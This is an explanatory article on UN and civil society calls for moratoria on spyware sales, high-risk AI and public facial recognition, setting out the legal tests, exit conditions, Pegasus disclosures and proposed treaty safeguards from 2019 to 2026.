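# Calls for International Moratoria on AI Mass Surveillance and Remote Biometric Tracking

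## What a surveillance moratorium is and who has called for one

A surveillance moratorium suspends the sale or use of a surveillance technology until governments meet stated conditions. Since 2019, UN human rights officials and independent experts have asked states to suspend the sale of spyware, the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights, and authorities' use of remote biometric recognition in public places. Spyware is software that secretly takes data from, or controls, a target's phone or computer. Remote biometric recognition identifies people at a distance by comparing their face, gait, voice or other bodily features with a database.

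The categories overlap. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) treats real-time facial recognition as an example of high-risk AI in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), the report in which it asked for a pause. Spyware need not involve AI, and someone has to choose its targets, while a camera running facial recognition scans everyone who walks past. Campaigners therefore describe such cameras as mass surveillance, meaning the monitoring of people in general rather than of named suspects. No treaty defines that term, and governments dispute the label. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes every police deployment of live facial recognition as "targeted, intelligence-led, time-bound, and geographically limited". Both descriptions can fit the same deployment, because officers are looking for a few people but the software has to scan everyone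 on the street to find them.

Human rights groups often campaign on spyware and facial recognition together. *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), a global survey by the London charity Privacy International, has a chapter on each.

### How remote biometric recognition works

Every biometric system compares a digital representation of a bodily feature with others in a database. The result is a probability that two of them belong to the same person, never a certainty. For faces in a live video feed, College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the official guidance for British forces, divides the process into six stages:

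1. Police compile a watchlist of photographs, for example of people wanted for offences, people subject to football banning orders or missing people at risk. Software converts each face into a set of numbers.
2. A camera films people as they move through a chosen area.
3. The software picks out the individual faces in the footage.
4. It measures the features of each face and creates a biometric template, a numerical description of that face.
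5. It compares the template with those on the watchlist.
6. Each comparison produces a similarity score. A score above a preset threshold triggers an alert, and a trained officer then reviews the match and decides whether to act on it.

Whoever sets the threshold faces a trade-off, because raising it makes the system miss more people on the list and lowering it makes the system flag more strangers. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the algorithm that two British police forces use, at the settings they use. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, it found an 89% chance of picking out a person on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 images. At that worst rate, a crowd of 60,000 would produce about ten false alerts. The government reports that the rate in practice has been far lower.

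Unless rules require deletion, an operator could keep all the data it collects, including the biometric templates of people who aren't on the watchlist. In Britain, the system deletes a template at once if it matches nobody, and police destroy the watchlist after each operation. Under the College of Policing's guidance, forces may keep data from a false alert for up to 31 days.

Retrospective recognition runs the same comparison later, on stored images. An investigator takes a picture from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media and searches it against a police database. British forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on their national database of photographs taken on arrest. Police use retrospective searches to identify an unknown face, whereas they use live recognition to find people they are already looking for in a crowd.

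British police also have a phone app that lets an officer photograph a person and check their identity on the spot. The College of Policing regards this as fundamentally different from live recognition because a person has chosen to submit that particular image. Its guidance also leaves out tracking, in which software would follow one person from camera to camera across a linked network, and covers only finding a person as they pass a camera. Adding tracking would be a small technical change, requiring more cameras, a connection between them and a record of each match.

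Unlocking a phone with one's face also relies on templates and scores, but the phone compares the face in front of it only with the template its owner chose to store. Engineers call this one-to-one matching, whereas a police search uses one-to-many matching. Biometric Update's *Australian HRC calls for partial facial recognition moratorium, new AI oversight* reported that the Australian Human Rights Commission judged one-to-many matching the greater risk to people's rights. A moratorium on remote recognition in public places would not affect phone unlocking.

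### Moratorium, ban, export control and red line

Campaigners and officials have several words for stopping a surveillance technology, and they do not always keep them apart.

| Measure | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The sale or use of a technology, sometimes only in certain settings | Governments meet the exit conditions, such as passing a law with safeguards |
| Ban | The sale or use of a technology, sometimes only in certain settings | Nothing built in; lawmakers would have to repeal it |
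| Export control | Particular sales abroad, where the exporting state sees a risk of abuse | A decision to license the sale |
| AI red line | A use or behaviour of AI, in every country that agrees to the prohibition | Nothing built in; the prohibition holds in all circumstances |

A moratorium's effect depends heavily on the conditions for lifting it. The Australian commission wanted to suspend facial and other biometric recognition in decisions that affect people's legal or similarly significant rights, "unless and until" legislation introduced effective safeguards. A parliament could meet that condition in one session. If nobody can meet the condition, the moratorium is effectively a ban, and if the condition is vague, any government can declare it met.

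Those who call for a ban reject exit conditions. Amnesty International (2021) joined more than 170 organisations in calling for a ban on biometric surveillance in publicly accessible spaces and in spaces that people cannot avoid. The ban would apply to private companies as well as the police, partly because companies pass the data they collect to the authorities.

Export controls are narrower than a moratorium because they do not cover a government that uses a technology on its own population or a company that sells to police in its own country. Officials normally decide on each sale separately, but UN officials have also proposed combining the two approaches. In reports from 2019 and 2020, a UN expert on freedom of expression and then the High Commissioner for Human Rights called for a moratorium on granting any export licences for surveillance technology.

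The term "red line" comes from a more recent debate about AI in general. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments signed by prominent scientists and former heads of state, applies it to AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It calls for an international agreement by the end of 2026 and lists mass surveillance as a possible subject, but does not formally endorse any specific line. The term is used more loosely at the UN. Biometric Update's *UN cautions govts to safeguard human rights in AI procurement* reports that Lyra Jakulevičienė, chair of the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, asked states, as regulators and buyers of AI, for "clear red lines" on real-time facial recognition and mass surveillance. A state could draw such lines in its own law, without an international agreement.

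A single appeal can combine several of these measures. ARTICLE 19's *International*, a joint statement on spyware and press freedom, called for an immediate moratorium on digital surveillance technologies and a separate ban on abusive commercial spyware and the companies that sell it.

### Who speaks at the United Nations

A headline that begins "UN calls for" may refer to any of several people and bodies, and their standing differs a good deal.

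The High Commissioner for Human Rights is the UN's senior human rights official and heads OHCHR. Michelle Bachelet held the post when the office made its calls in 2020 and 2021; Volker Türk holds it now. The High Commissioner often reports at the request of states. The 2021 report, for example, responded to a Human Rights Council resolution that asked for a study of AI and privacy. But its recommendations are the High Commissioner's own, and states did not accept them by requesting the study.

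The Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs, each of whom reports on one right, theme or country. They act in their individual capacity, are not UN staff and receive no salary. UN News' *Spyware* explained this status in 2021, when eight UN experts, including three special rapporteurs, issued a joint call. Some rapporteurs return to the subject for years. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, advocated a moratorium on certain biometric technologies in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *UN cautions against biometrics in counterterrorism campaigns*. Nexa Center (2026), an Italian research centre, lists a report from the same mandate, dated 19 June 2026, on facial recognition in policing, counter-terrorism and national security.

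Governments adopt resolutions in the Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, and the General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN member states. These resolutions carry more political weight than an expert's report because states have voted for them, but on a matter like this they are also recommendations. None of the calls listed at the end of this section came from either body.

No state has a legal duty to obey any of these calls. A moratorium would take effect only if a government or parliament adopted it, or if a group of states wrote it into a treaty. The experts of 2021 knew this, because they were repeating a request from 2019 and complained that the international community had not paid attention to it.

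### The right to privacy and the test for limiting it

People calling for a moratorium base their case on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that join it. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence, and entitles everyone to legal protection against it.

States may therefore limit privacy, but the interference must not be unlawful or arbitrary. According to OHCHR, interference is unlawful unless a law permits it and specifies in detail the circumstances in which the authorities may act. OHCHR considers interference arbitrary if a law permits it but it is unreasonable in the particular case. Together, these two requirements produce the test of legality, necessity and proportionality.

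Suppose a police force wants to run live facial recognition at a railway station. The legality requirement means that a sufficiently detailed law has to allow it. The force also needs a legitimate aim, such as finding people wanted for violent crimes. Necessity requires that the cameras be able to achieve that aim and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. If officers with photographs would find the same people, the force has to send the officers instead. Proportionality means weighing the deployment's benefits against its harms, including the intrusion on thousands of travellers who are not on any watchlist. OHCHR adds that a state must count the surveillance already in place, since several measures that look tolerable on their own may be excessive together. Finally, no measure may impair the essence of the right.

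Some measures fail the test regardless of safeguards. OHCHR gives the example of a law requiring telephone companies to store everyone's communications data indiscriminately, which it considers disproportionate in itself. The test can therefore support a permanent prohibition as well as a set of conditions.

The Covenant also obliges states to protect people from intrusion by private parties, so a government still has duties when shopping centres operate the cameras. Companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty.

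Police accept that a test of this kind applies to them. The College of Policing tells British forces that live facial recognition engages the right to privacy of passers-by as well as of people on the watchlist, under the equivalent article of the European Convention on Human Rights. It wants forces to commit to using the technology only where less intrusive methods would not viably achieve the objective. The disagreement is over whether deployments pass the test. Supporters of regulated use believe some already do. Those who want a moratorium believe states have not yet shown this, and those who want a ban believe scanning the public can never pass.

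### Main calls, 2019 to 2026

- May 2019: David Kaye, special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called for an immediate moratorium on surveillance technology, as UN News later recalled.
- June 2020: Bachelet sought a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful protests until states met certain conditions, according to South Asia Times' *Facial Recognition Software Comes Under UN Scrutiny*.
- June 2021: Amnesty International and more than 170 organisations called for a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces.
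- August 2021: Eight UN experts called for a global moratorium on the sale and transfer of surveillance technology, UN News reported.
- September 2021: OHCHR recommended moratoriums on high-risk AI and on remote biometric recognition in public spaces.
- September 2022: OHCHR called for moratoriums on hacking tools and public biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *UN human rights office warns biometrics and digital ID among surveillance tools*.
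- March 2023: Ní Aoláin advocated a moratorium on certain biometric technologies, Biometric Update reported.
- June 2023: UN experts sought "red lines" for technologies that claim to recognise emotion or gender, according to UN News' *Regulation essential to curb AI for surveillance, disinformation* (2023).
- March 2024: A UN toolkit told police not to identify or track peaceful protesters with facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*.
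- June 2025: The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights asked states for red lines on real-time remote facial recognition and mass surveillance, Biometric Update reported.
- September 2025: Scientists and political figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported.
- 7 September 2026: Türk asked governments to agree on red lines for AI and to establish independent verification of its safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).
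- 14 September 2026: Türk wrote to states and developers asking them to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported.
- By 29 September 2026: More than 60 civil society organisations and experts had called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

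## The UN human rights office's case for a pause

In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, asked states to suspend the use of remote biometric recognition in public places. A year earlier she had limited this request to peaceful protests. Her 2021 report for OHCHR mainly covers AI and privacy across policing, public services, employment and social media. Only three of its 61 paragraphs deal with biometric recognition, so the argument is brief, and some of its most important terms are undefined.

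Bachelet wanted a pause because assessing and addressing the risks of a new technology takes time, and governments were already using this one. “We cannot afford to continue playing catch-up regarding AI,” she said when the report came out, according to Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*. Under a moratorium, a police force would have to justify a system before using it, whereas normally the force starts using the system and a court may decide years later that its use was illegal.

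### Misidentification, profiling and tracking

Bachelet had described the consequences of wrong biometric matches in her report on protests, OHCHR's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020). When cameras scan a large crowd, a facial recognition system with a low error rate can still wrongly flag hundreds of people, and police may detain or prosecute some of them. She also warned that the software was less accurate for women and for people with dark skin. One of the two studies she cited, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had tested software that classifies faces by gender, which is a different task from finding a face on a watchlist, so it was only indirect evidence about police systems.

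Profiling is a separate problem. Authorities can use facial recognition to sort people by ethnicity, race, national origin or gender without knowing anyone's name. More accurate software would not help, because it would be more useful to a government that wanted to single out an ethnic group.

In the 2021 report, Bachelet argued that remote biometric recognition "dramatically increases" the ability of authorities to identify and follow people systematically in public. Police have filmed demonstrations for decades, but somebody had to recognise the faces, and most people in a crowd stayed anonymous. Software can now identify many or all of them. Bachelet expected people to become less free to speak, assemble, associate and move around when they can no longer go about unobserved. She welcomed recent efforts to limit or ban real-time recognition.

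British police could object that they don't do this. A police van on a high street that scans for a few thousand faces and deletes everyone else's templates creates no record of where people went. But Bachelet was writing about the ability that states acquire, and a later government could keep the cameras and change the deletion rule. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a system by its present rules or by what the same equipment could do under different ones.

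### A ban and two moratoriums

Bachelet recommended banning AI applications that cannot be used in compliance with human rights law. Her examples were social scoring, in which a government rates individuals, and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds. She did not ask for a permanent ban on facial recognition.

She also recommended a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights. The moratorium could apply to software in any field, including welfare, hiring and policing.

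Bachelet's moratorium on remote biometric recognition is narrower. It covers use in public spaces but not sales, so on its own it would let a company keep selling the equipment to a police force that could not yet use it. The two moratoriums overlap, however. Elsewhere in the report, Bachelet gave remote real-time facial recognition as an example of "potentially high-risk technology", which suggests that states should suspend its sale as well. It is less clear whether they should suspend sales of retrospective recognition systems. The biometric moratorium isn't limited to real-time systems, but Bachelet did not list searches of stored images as high-risk, and a manufacturer could argue that it remained free to sell software for them.

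### What would end each moratorium

Between 2020 and 2022 the office described the exit conditions in several ways, some much stricter than others.

| Source | What states would suspend | What would end the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OHCHR, 2020 | Facial recognition at peaceful assemblies | Authorities show compliance with privacy and data protection standards, no significant accuracy problems and no discriminatory impact, and states take five further steps |
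| OHCHR, 2021, discussion of regulation | Use of potentially high-risk technology, such as remote real-time facial recognition | Assurance that its use "cannot violate human rights" |
| OHCHR, 2021, recommendation on high-risk AI | Sale and use of high-risk AI systems | Adequate safeguards are in place |
| OHCHR, 2021, recommendation on biometrics | Use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces | The same conditions as in 2020, including the five steps |
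| OHCHR, 2022 | Sale and use of surveillance systems, including biometric systems that can identify or classify people in public | Adequate safeguards are in place, including domestic and export controls |

Taken literally, no technology could meet the condition "cannot violate human rights", so the moratorium would become a ban. Even a notebook would fail if police used it to list the members of a disfavoured church. A milder reading is that law and technical design together must prevent violations when police use the system as intended. Bachelet's formal recommendations support the milder reading, since neither moratorium repeats the phrase. Still, campaigners who want the cameras removed permanently can quote the phrase, and the report doesn't give governments a clear reply.

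The phrase "adequate safeguards" has the opposite weakness. The recommendation on high-risk AI sets no standard for adequacy, so it provides no basis for disputing a government's claim that its own safeguards are adequate.

The biometric moratorium has the most usable conditions, because an outsider could check most of them. The UN human rights office says states should keep the moratorium "at least until" they meet these conditions, which leaves the office free to ask for more.

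### The conditions applied to a railway station

In the earlier example, a police force plans to run live facial recognition at a railway station every Friday evening for a year, using a private company's software and a watchlist of 3,000 people with outstanding arrest warrants.

The force would first have to show that it complies with privacy and data protection standards. It would also need evidence that the software has no significant accuracy problems and no discriminatory impact. A laboratory score would not be enough for this, because results depend on the threshold, the lighting and the people who use the station. The five steps from OHCHR's 2020 report come on top of that:

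1. **Human rights due diligence**, before deployment and for as long as the system is in use. The force would examine who passes through the station, which groups the watchlist over-represents and what happens to a traveller whom officers stop by mistake. It would repeat the exercise when the company updates the software.
2. **Independent and impartial oversight**, for example by a data protection authority. States should also "consider" requiring an independent body to authorise facial recognition in advance, but only at assemblies. On an ordinary Friday the force could start without anyone's permission.
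3. **Strict privacy and data protection laws** on how police collect, keep and analyse personal data, including facial templates. The force cannot take this step, because only the legislature can pass the law.
4. **Transparency.** The force would consult the public, experts and civil society groups, and publish the supplier's name, how it acquired the system and how accurate the system is. Travellers would need to know that cameras may be scanning them.
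5. **Due diligence by the supplier.** The force would ask the company to look for human rights problems in its own product and deal with them. It would also make sure that data protection and non-discrimination requirements are part of the design.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in Britain found South Wales Police's use of facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had not met its legal duty to consider whether its practices could discriminate. Computer Weekly reported that the system's manufacturer, the Japanese company NEC, would not disclose the details needed to test it for bias, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not relieve the force of its duty. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose such details, a police force therefore has to buy from someone else or do without. In 2021 Bachelet similarly advised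 states to avoid AI systems that can seriously harm human rights and that nobody can properly audit.

Even if the force completed all five steps, the Friday deployment might still be unlawful. Bachelet separately required every use of AI that interferes with rights to be necessary and proportionate. Meeting the exit conditions would end the moratorium, but the force would still have to show that this operation, with its particular cameras and watchlist, met those two requirements.

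It is also unclear whether the moratorium would end for a whole country at once, because a data protection law applies nationally, while due diligence and accuracy depend on each force and its equipment. It would be most workable for a country to pass the law first and each force to qualify afterwards.

### Who would decide

Bachelet wanted "the authorities responsible" to demonstrate that they had met the conditions, but she did not say who would judge whether they had. The police force at the railway station is one of those authorities, so without an outside judge it could commission a study, decide for itself that it had met the conditions, and begin.

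In its 2021 report, OHCHR called for oversight of AI by some combination of administrative, judicial and parliamentary bodies, and suggested that data protection authorities, anti-discrimination bodies and national human rights institutions should all take part. It did not give any of them the power to lift or reimpose the moratorium. These bodies could easily disagree. For example, a data protection regulator might be satisfied with the deletion rules while an anti-discrimination body objected to the makeup of the watchlist.

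No UN body would certify the results either, so each state would decide for itself when its moratorium had ended. This might work tolerably where regulators are independent and well funded, but it would be a weak check elsewhere. OHCHR's report on discrimination and privacy, *El derecho a la privacidad en la era digital* (2025), notes that many states lack sufficient rules, including data protection laws, and that authorities in others may have little capacity to enforce the rules they have. A state without a working regulator cannot meet the conditions, so its moratorium should last longest. But its government would also face the least resistance if it simply announced that the conditions had been met.

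### Which systems count as high-risk

A moratorium on the sale of high-risk AI needs a list or definition of the systems it covers, and the 2021 report has neither. Bachelet wrote that legal requirements should become stricter as the risk to human rights rises, and she named priority sectors for regulators: law enforcement, national security, criminal justice, social protection, employment, health care, education and finance. If every AI system in those sectors were high-risk, states would have to stop the sale of software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or reads medical scans. She cannot have meant to include all of these products, since she also wrote that AI could be a "tremendous force for good", but she gave no rule for deciding which ones should stay on the market.

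Sales are also difficult to regulate because the risk often depends on what the buyer does. A company can sell the same face-matching software to a photo archive and to a secret police force. Bachelet recognised this when she wrote of systems that are risky "when deployed in certain contexts". A regulator deciding whether to block a sale must predict the context. The moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places avoids most of this problem because its definition includes the place and the purpose. Officials could enforce it as written, whereas the moratorium on high-risk AI would need much more legislation to make clear what it prohibited.

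### Whether better accuracy would be enough

Critics who want a permanent ban might say that a state could easily meet the accuracy condition by reducing its error rate and publishing the result, and then continue scanning. In 2020 the office itself wrote of "remarkable accuracy gains in recent years", and the British government can already cite laboratory figures.

The criticism is partly right. Misidentification is the concern that engineers are best able to address and the one that the exit conditions spell out most clearly. But none of the five steps restricts tracking by limiting the number of cameras, preventing a state from linking them or capping the size of a watchlist. A network that identified everyone in a city without a single mistake would satisfy the accuracy condition and give the state more of the power that Bachelet feared.

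Whether the other conditions would stop such a network depends on what "privacy and data protection standards" means. If the phrase covers only rules on storage, security and deletion, a careful police force can comply. If it includes the whole human rights test, the force has to show that scanning thousands of travellers is proportionate, and a city-wide network would almost certainly fail. The broader reading fits the 2021 report better, because Bachelet treated proportionality as part of the right to privacy. Under that reading, a government that fixed only its error rate would have met one condition out of several. Bachelet could have prevented this argument over meaning by stating a limit on scale.

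In the 2025 report, OHCHR accepted that developers may be able to reduce differences in accuracy by skin tone and sex, but said that other problems would remain. States have tended to aim surveillance at marginalised and poor communities, and some have used biometric recognition to identify and track peaceful protesters and dissidents. The office considers this use discrimination on grounds of political opinion, even when the software is accurate.

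### How the office's position has developed

In 2020, alongside its call for a moratorium, OHCHR told states never to use facial recognition to identify people taking part peacefully in an assembly. It set no condition for lifting this prohibition, so its position on protests was already stricter than a temporary pause. Once the moratorium ended, police could at most look for people suspected of serious crimes, and the office noted doubts about whether facial recognition at a peaceful protest could ever be necessary and proportionate.

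In August 2022 the office extended this kind of limit to public places generally. It concluded that general monitoring of people in public is "almost invariably disproportionate" and that surveillance should focus on particular places and times where evidence points to a threat. States should use biometric recognition in public only against serious crimes or serious threats to public safety, with independent authorisation and regular independent audits, and only after meeting the earlier conditions. These recommendations added much of what the 2021 conditions lacked. Under them, the force at the railway station would need evidence about the Fridays in question to run its cameras every Friday for a year. It would have to remove people with warrants for minor offences from its watchlist. It might also have to leave out missing people, whom British forces do search for, unless it had reason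 to suspect a serious crime.

The 2022 moratorium was also wider. It covered sales at home and abroad, and applied to systems that can identify or classify people in public, whatever the buyer intends. The condition for lifting it, however, went back to "adequate safeguards". The same report extended the moratorium to hacking tools.

The change reflected a fuller account of how surveillance grows. Analysts expected the world to have more than a billion surveillance cameras in 2021. By 2016, over 40% of new network cameras had built-in video analysis, up from less than 2% in 2010. Authorities can combine the footage with social media data and government databases, or buy data they lack. Thousands of law enforcement agencies had used Clearview AI's facial recognition tool, which the company built by collecting billions of photographs from the internet. The office warned that retrospective recognition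 could be as intrusive as live recognition if police did not use it with great restraint.

OHCHR also warned of function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes its builders did not announce. It advised states to consider what might happen to a surveillance system if the political landscape changes. That advice is reasonable, but it makes the exit conditions harder to meet, because a regulator who can check how a police force handles templates today cannot certify what the next government will do with them.

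Some of the evidence in the 2022 report is weaker than the argument it supports. To show that surveillance discourages people from exercising their rights, the office cited a 2015 survey in which 25% of those who knew of Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance programmes, had changed how they used technology. In another study, between 34% and 61% of writers, depending on the country, had avoided certain topics or considered doing so. In Norway, 39% of respondents said they would avoid words that the police monitor. These findings are self-reported and mostly concern surveillance of communications, so they make it plausible that cameras keep people away from protests but don't measure whether they do.

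The office also doubted whether public surveillance works. Most of the studies it cited found modest reductions at best in some crimes, such as theft from vehicles, and generally no effect on violent crime. These studies of ordinary video surveillance are a good reason to question blanket camera coverage, but they do not measure how well facial recognition finds people on a watchlist, which is the benefit police usually claim for it.

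The moratorium has become less prominent in OHCHR's reports since 2022. In 2025 the office recommended that states considering biometric technologies comply strictly with necessity and proportionality, and it mentioned the moratorium in a footnote citing the three earlier reports. The office may still support the moratorium as strongly as before, since the 2025 report is about discrimination and the office asked states to read it together with its earlier recommendations.

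In a June 2026 report, the office takes a somewhat different approach, asking states to assess human rights risks continuously throughout the life of an AI system, especially in policing, welfare, migration and military use, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. It recommends that states refrain from or prohibit deployment in such fields where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The office also asked for independent impact assessments when governments buy AI, oversight bodies with enough resources, and an end to excessive claims of trade secrecy that obstruct access to justice. These measures would have helped in the South Wales case, and they partly settle who checks the evidence.

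The June recommendations ask states to decide case by case, and the summary lists no general moratorium among them. By September, Volker Türk was seeking international red lines for AI as a whole, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then he had also called self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026).

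## The UN experts' case for halting spyware sales

UN experts called for a halt to spyware sales before the High Commissioner called for one on AI or facial recognition. David Kaye, then special rapporteur on freedom of expression, made the request in May 2019 in his report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Surveillance and human rights* (2019). A month later, he told the Council that the world was witnessing "a surveillance free for all", according to UN Geneva (2019).

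Kaye was mainly concerned with companies that sell governments secret access to a person's phone, computer or communications. In one case, agents of the Ethiopian government sent an activist a document carrying FinSpy, a program from the German-British company Gamma Group. The document reached the computer of an Ethiopian-born American in Maryland, who alleged that FinSpy recorded his family's video calls and emails, logged his keystrokes and sent the results to servers in Ethiopia. In Mexico, people reporting on corruption and the drug trade received text messages with links. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found that the links installed Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Citizen Lab identified Pegasus targets in 45 countries.

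Nearly everything the public knew about the spyware trade came from groups like Citizen Lab and investigative journalists. Some vendors claimed to vet their customers, but Kaye found no public information suggesting that they gave human rights decisive weight in sales decisions. Vendors also stayed involved after the sale. They trained customers to get more out of the software, and one reportedly signed annual support contracts that included technical upgrades.

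Victims had almost no way to seek redress. An American appeals court ruled in 2017 that the man in Maryland could not sue Ethiopia. Amnesty International asked Israel's defence ministry to revoke NSO's export licence after an Amnesty employee received a suspicious message that researchers linked to Pegasus. The ministry would neither confirm nor deny that the licence existed, but told Amnesty that its licences to NSO were consistent with international obligations. The main international agreement on such exports, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a non-binding scheme in which 42 states agree on lists of sensitive goods. Its purpose is regional and international security, and it had no guidelines on human rights.

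Kaye concluded that a comprehensive system for controlling these tools "hardly exists". Building one would take time, and until then journalists and activists would be vulnerable to governments that could buy any tools they wanted. He therefore wanted sales to stop first.

### When sales could resume

Kaye formally recommended that states suspend the "export, sale, transfer, use or servicing" of privately developed surveillance tools until they had a system of safeguards that complied with human rights. He also set more specific tests.

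Companies would have to produce convincing evidence of their precautions, including contracts that prohibit abusive targeting, kill switches for misused software, regular audits with published findings, and a complaints procedure that could lead to compensation. Governments would stop granting export licences until either technical restrictions could confine the tools to lawful purposes, or the tools would go only to countries where an independent and impartial judicial body had to authorise their use.

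The technical test looks almost impossible to meet. Software can't distinguish a drug trafficker's phone from that of a reporter who writes about drug traffickers, and a kill switch is useful only if somebody at the company notices the abuse. The judicial test is easier to apply, because an official can read the buyer's laws and look at its courts, but a country can pass it and still abuse the tools. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta 2025), a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes reports of spyware attacks on journalists and political opponents in European democracies. Kaye wanted buyers' laws to be stricter, allowing surveillance only for the most serious crimes and prohibiting the hacking of journalists by default. However, he listed these as duties of the buying government and did not include them in the test for granting licences.

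The Council did not take up his proposal. Computer Weekly's *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur's call for halt to spyware sales* noted that a technology resolution the Council adopted that July did not mention his report.

### The Pegasus disclosures and the appeals of 2021

On 18 July 2021 Amnesty and Forbidden Stories, a media non-profit in Paris, published the first results of an investigation into a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's clients had selected as potential targets. The journalists identified potential clients in 11 countries and found the numbers of at least 180 reporters on the list. A number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone, but Amnesty's forensic tests found NSO's Pegasus spyware on several of the phones, including those of two founders of the Indian news site The Wire. NSO rejected the allegations.

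Two appeals followed within a month. On 27 July, 146 civil society organisations and 28 independent experts published an open letter to states, according to BHRRC's *Joint open letter by civil society organizations & independent experts* (2021). Kaye, whose term as rapporteur had ended, signed it. On 12 August, the eight UN experts issued their own statement. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Experts Call for Moratorium* lists them as Irene Khan, Kaye's successor; Mary Lawlor, the rapporteur on human rights defenders; Clément Voulé, the rapporteur on peaceful assembly; and the five members of the Working Group on Business and Human Rights.

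The UN experts asked all states to suspend the sale and transfer of surveillance technology until regulations guaranteed that its use would comply with human rights. The *Joint open letter by civil society organizations and independent experts*, published by ARTICLE 19, also called for suspending the technology's use. A government that already had Pegasus could therefore have kept hacking phones under the UN experts' proposal, but not under the letter's.

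The UN experts urged Israel to disclose how it had reviewed NSO's exports, and asked NSO to publish the findings of any internal investigation. The civil society groups, by contrast, wanted Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus to revoke NSO's licences immediately.

The UN experts also left out servicing, which Kaye had included, and this may matter more than their omission of use. Spyware often gets into a phone through a flaw that the phone's manufacturer doesn't know about. Once the manufacturer fixes it, the spyware customer needs another way in, usually from the vendor. A halt on servicing would therefore gradually disable the tools that governments already own, without anyone having to enforce a ban inside an intelligence agency. One could read "transfer" as covering updates, but the experts did not say so.

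### Later calls and a draft treaty

By 2023, seven current and former special rapporteurs had supported a moratorium, according to a joint submission by civil society groups, Statewatch's *Spyware "culture of impunity" must be countered*. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the rapporteur on counter-terrorism, made the most detailed proposal. In *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies* (2023), she agreed that states should suspend transfers of spyware and did not rule out a permanent ban. She also wanted states to stop supplying high-risk technologies to any government with a history of violations confirmed by UN bodies. This would give licensing officials a list to work from, although it would probably omit some of the European governments that have faced accusations.

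She hoped that regulation might make a permanent ban unnecessary, and drafted commitments for states to adopt, perhaps as a treaty. The main ones were:

- Spyware must not open everything on a device automatically. The user has to select the types of data and any contacts to monitor.
- Each tool must keep a permanent record, which nobody can edit, of what the user did and which customer bought it.
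- A company may sell spyware only if it can prove that there is "no tangible risk" of the buyer using it to violate human rights. The buyer's assurances are not enough.
- A company may not sell to the agencies of a state that has not signed.
- Likely victims can sue the company in the ordinary courts of its home country.

The right to sue would have helped the man in Maryland, who could have sued the vendor instead of a foreign government. The "no tangible risk" standard, which resembles the High Commissioner's phrase "cannot violate human rights", is more doubtful because a strict court might find that hardly any sale met it. The civil society groups nevertheless adopted the same words as their test for lifting the moratorium.

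Since then, UN experts have said more about safeguards and less about a general halt. In 2025, UN guidance on transnational repression called for a ban on selling surveillance tools that help governments pursue their critics abroad, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN warns governments hunting critics across borders*. In April 2026, several rapporteurs, including those on privacy and counter-terrorism, issued a joint warning about digital surveillance, as CADE's *UN experts warn of digital surveillance risks to human rights* reported. They asked for stronger safeguards, and JURIST's account, *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies*, mentions no moratorium.

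Gina Romero, the current rapporteur on peaceful assembly and association, presented a report on digital surveillance in June 2026. *On the State's Radar* (Ghosh, 2026) says her recommendations included weighing each technology's harm against its usefulness in context. In *The quiet erosion of collective action under digital surveillance*, Romero asked governments and companies to take a precautionary approach and to assess how surveillance systems operate as a whole. This advice is sensible but harder to turn into a halt on sales, because an export official considers one product at a time. Outside the UN, *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) called for a binding and enforceable framework for spyware.

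### Why the experts target the sale

Vendors are easier to find than the people who use their products. Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware and other tools for covertly monitoring communications, just over half of them in Europe. Kaye cited an earlier Privacy International count of more than 500 companies, so the number depends on what one includes. There are many vendors, but the number of governments that would have to act is manageable.

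Many of these governments already have officials who can refuse a sale. Since 2012, the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU have added five categories of surveillance tools to their export control lists. A government that wanted a moratorium could begin by telling its licensing office to stop approving exports of these tools. Kaye admitted that exports were "an imperfect proxy" for the real problem, which is how governments use them.

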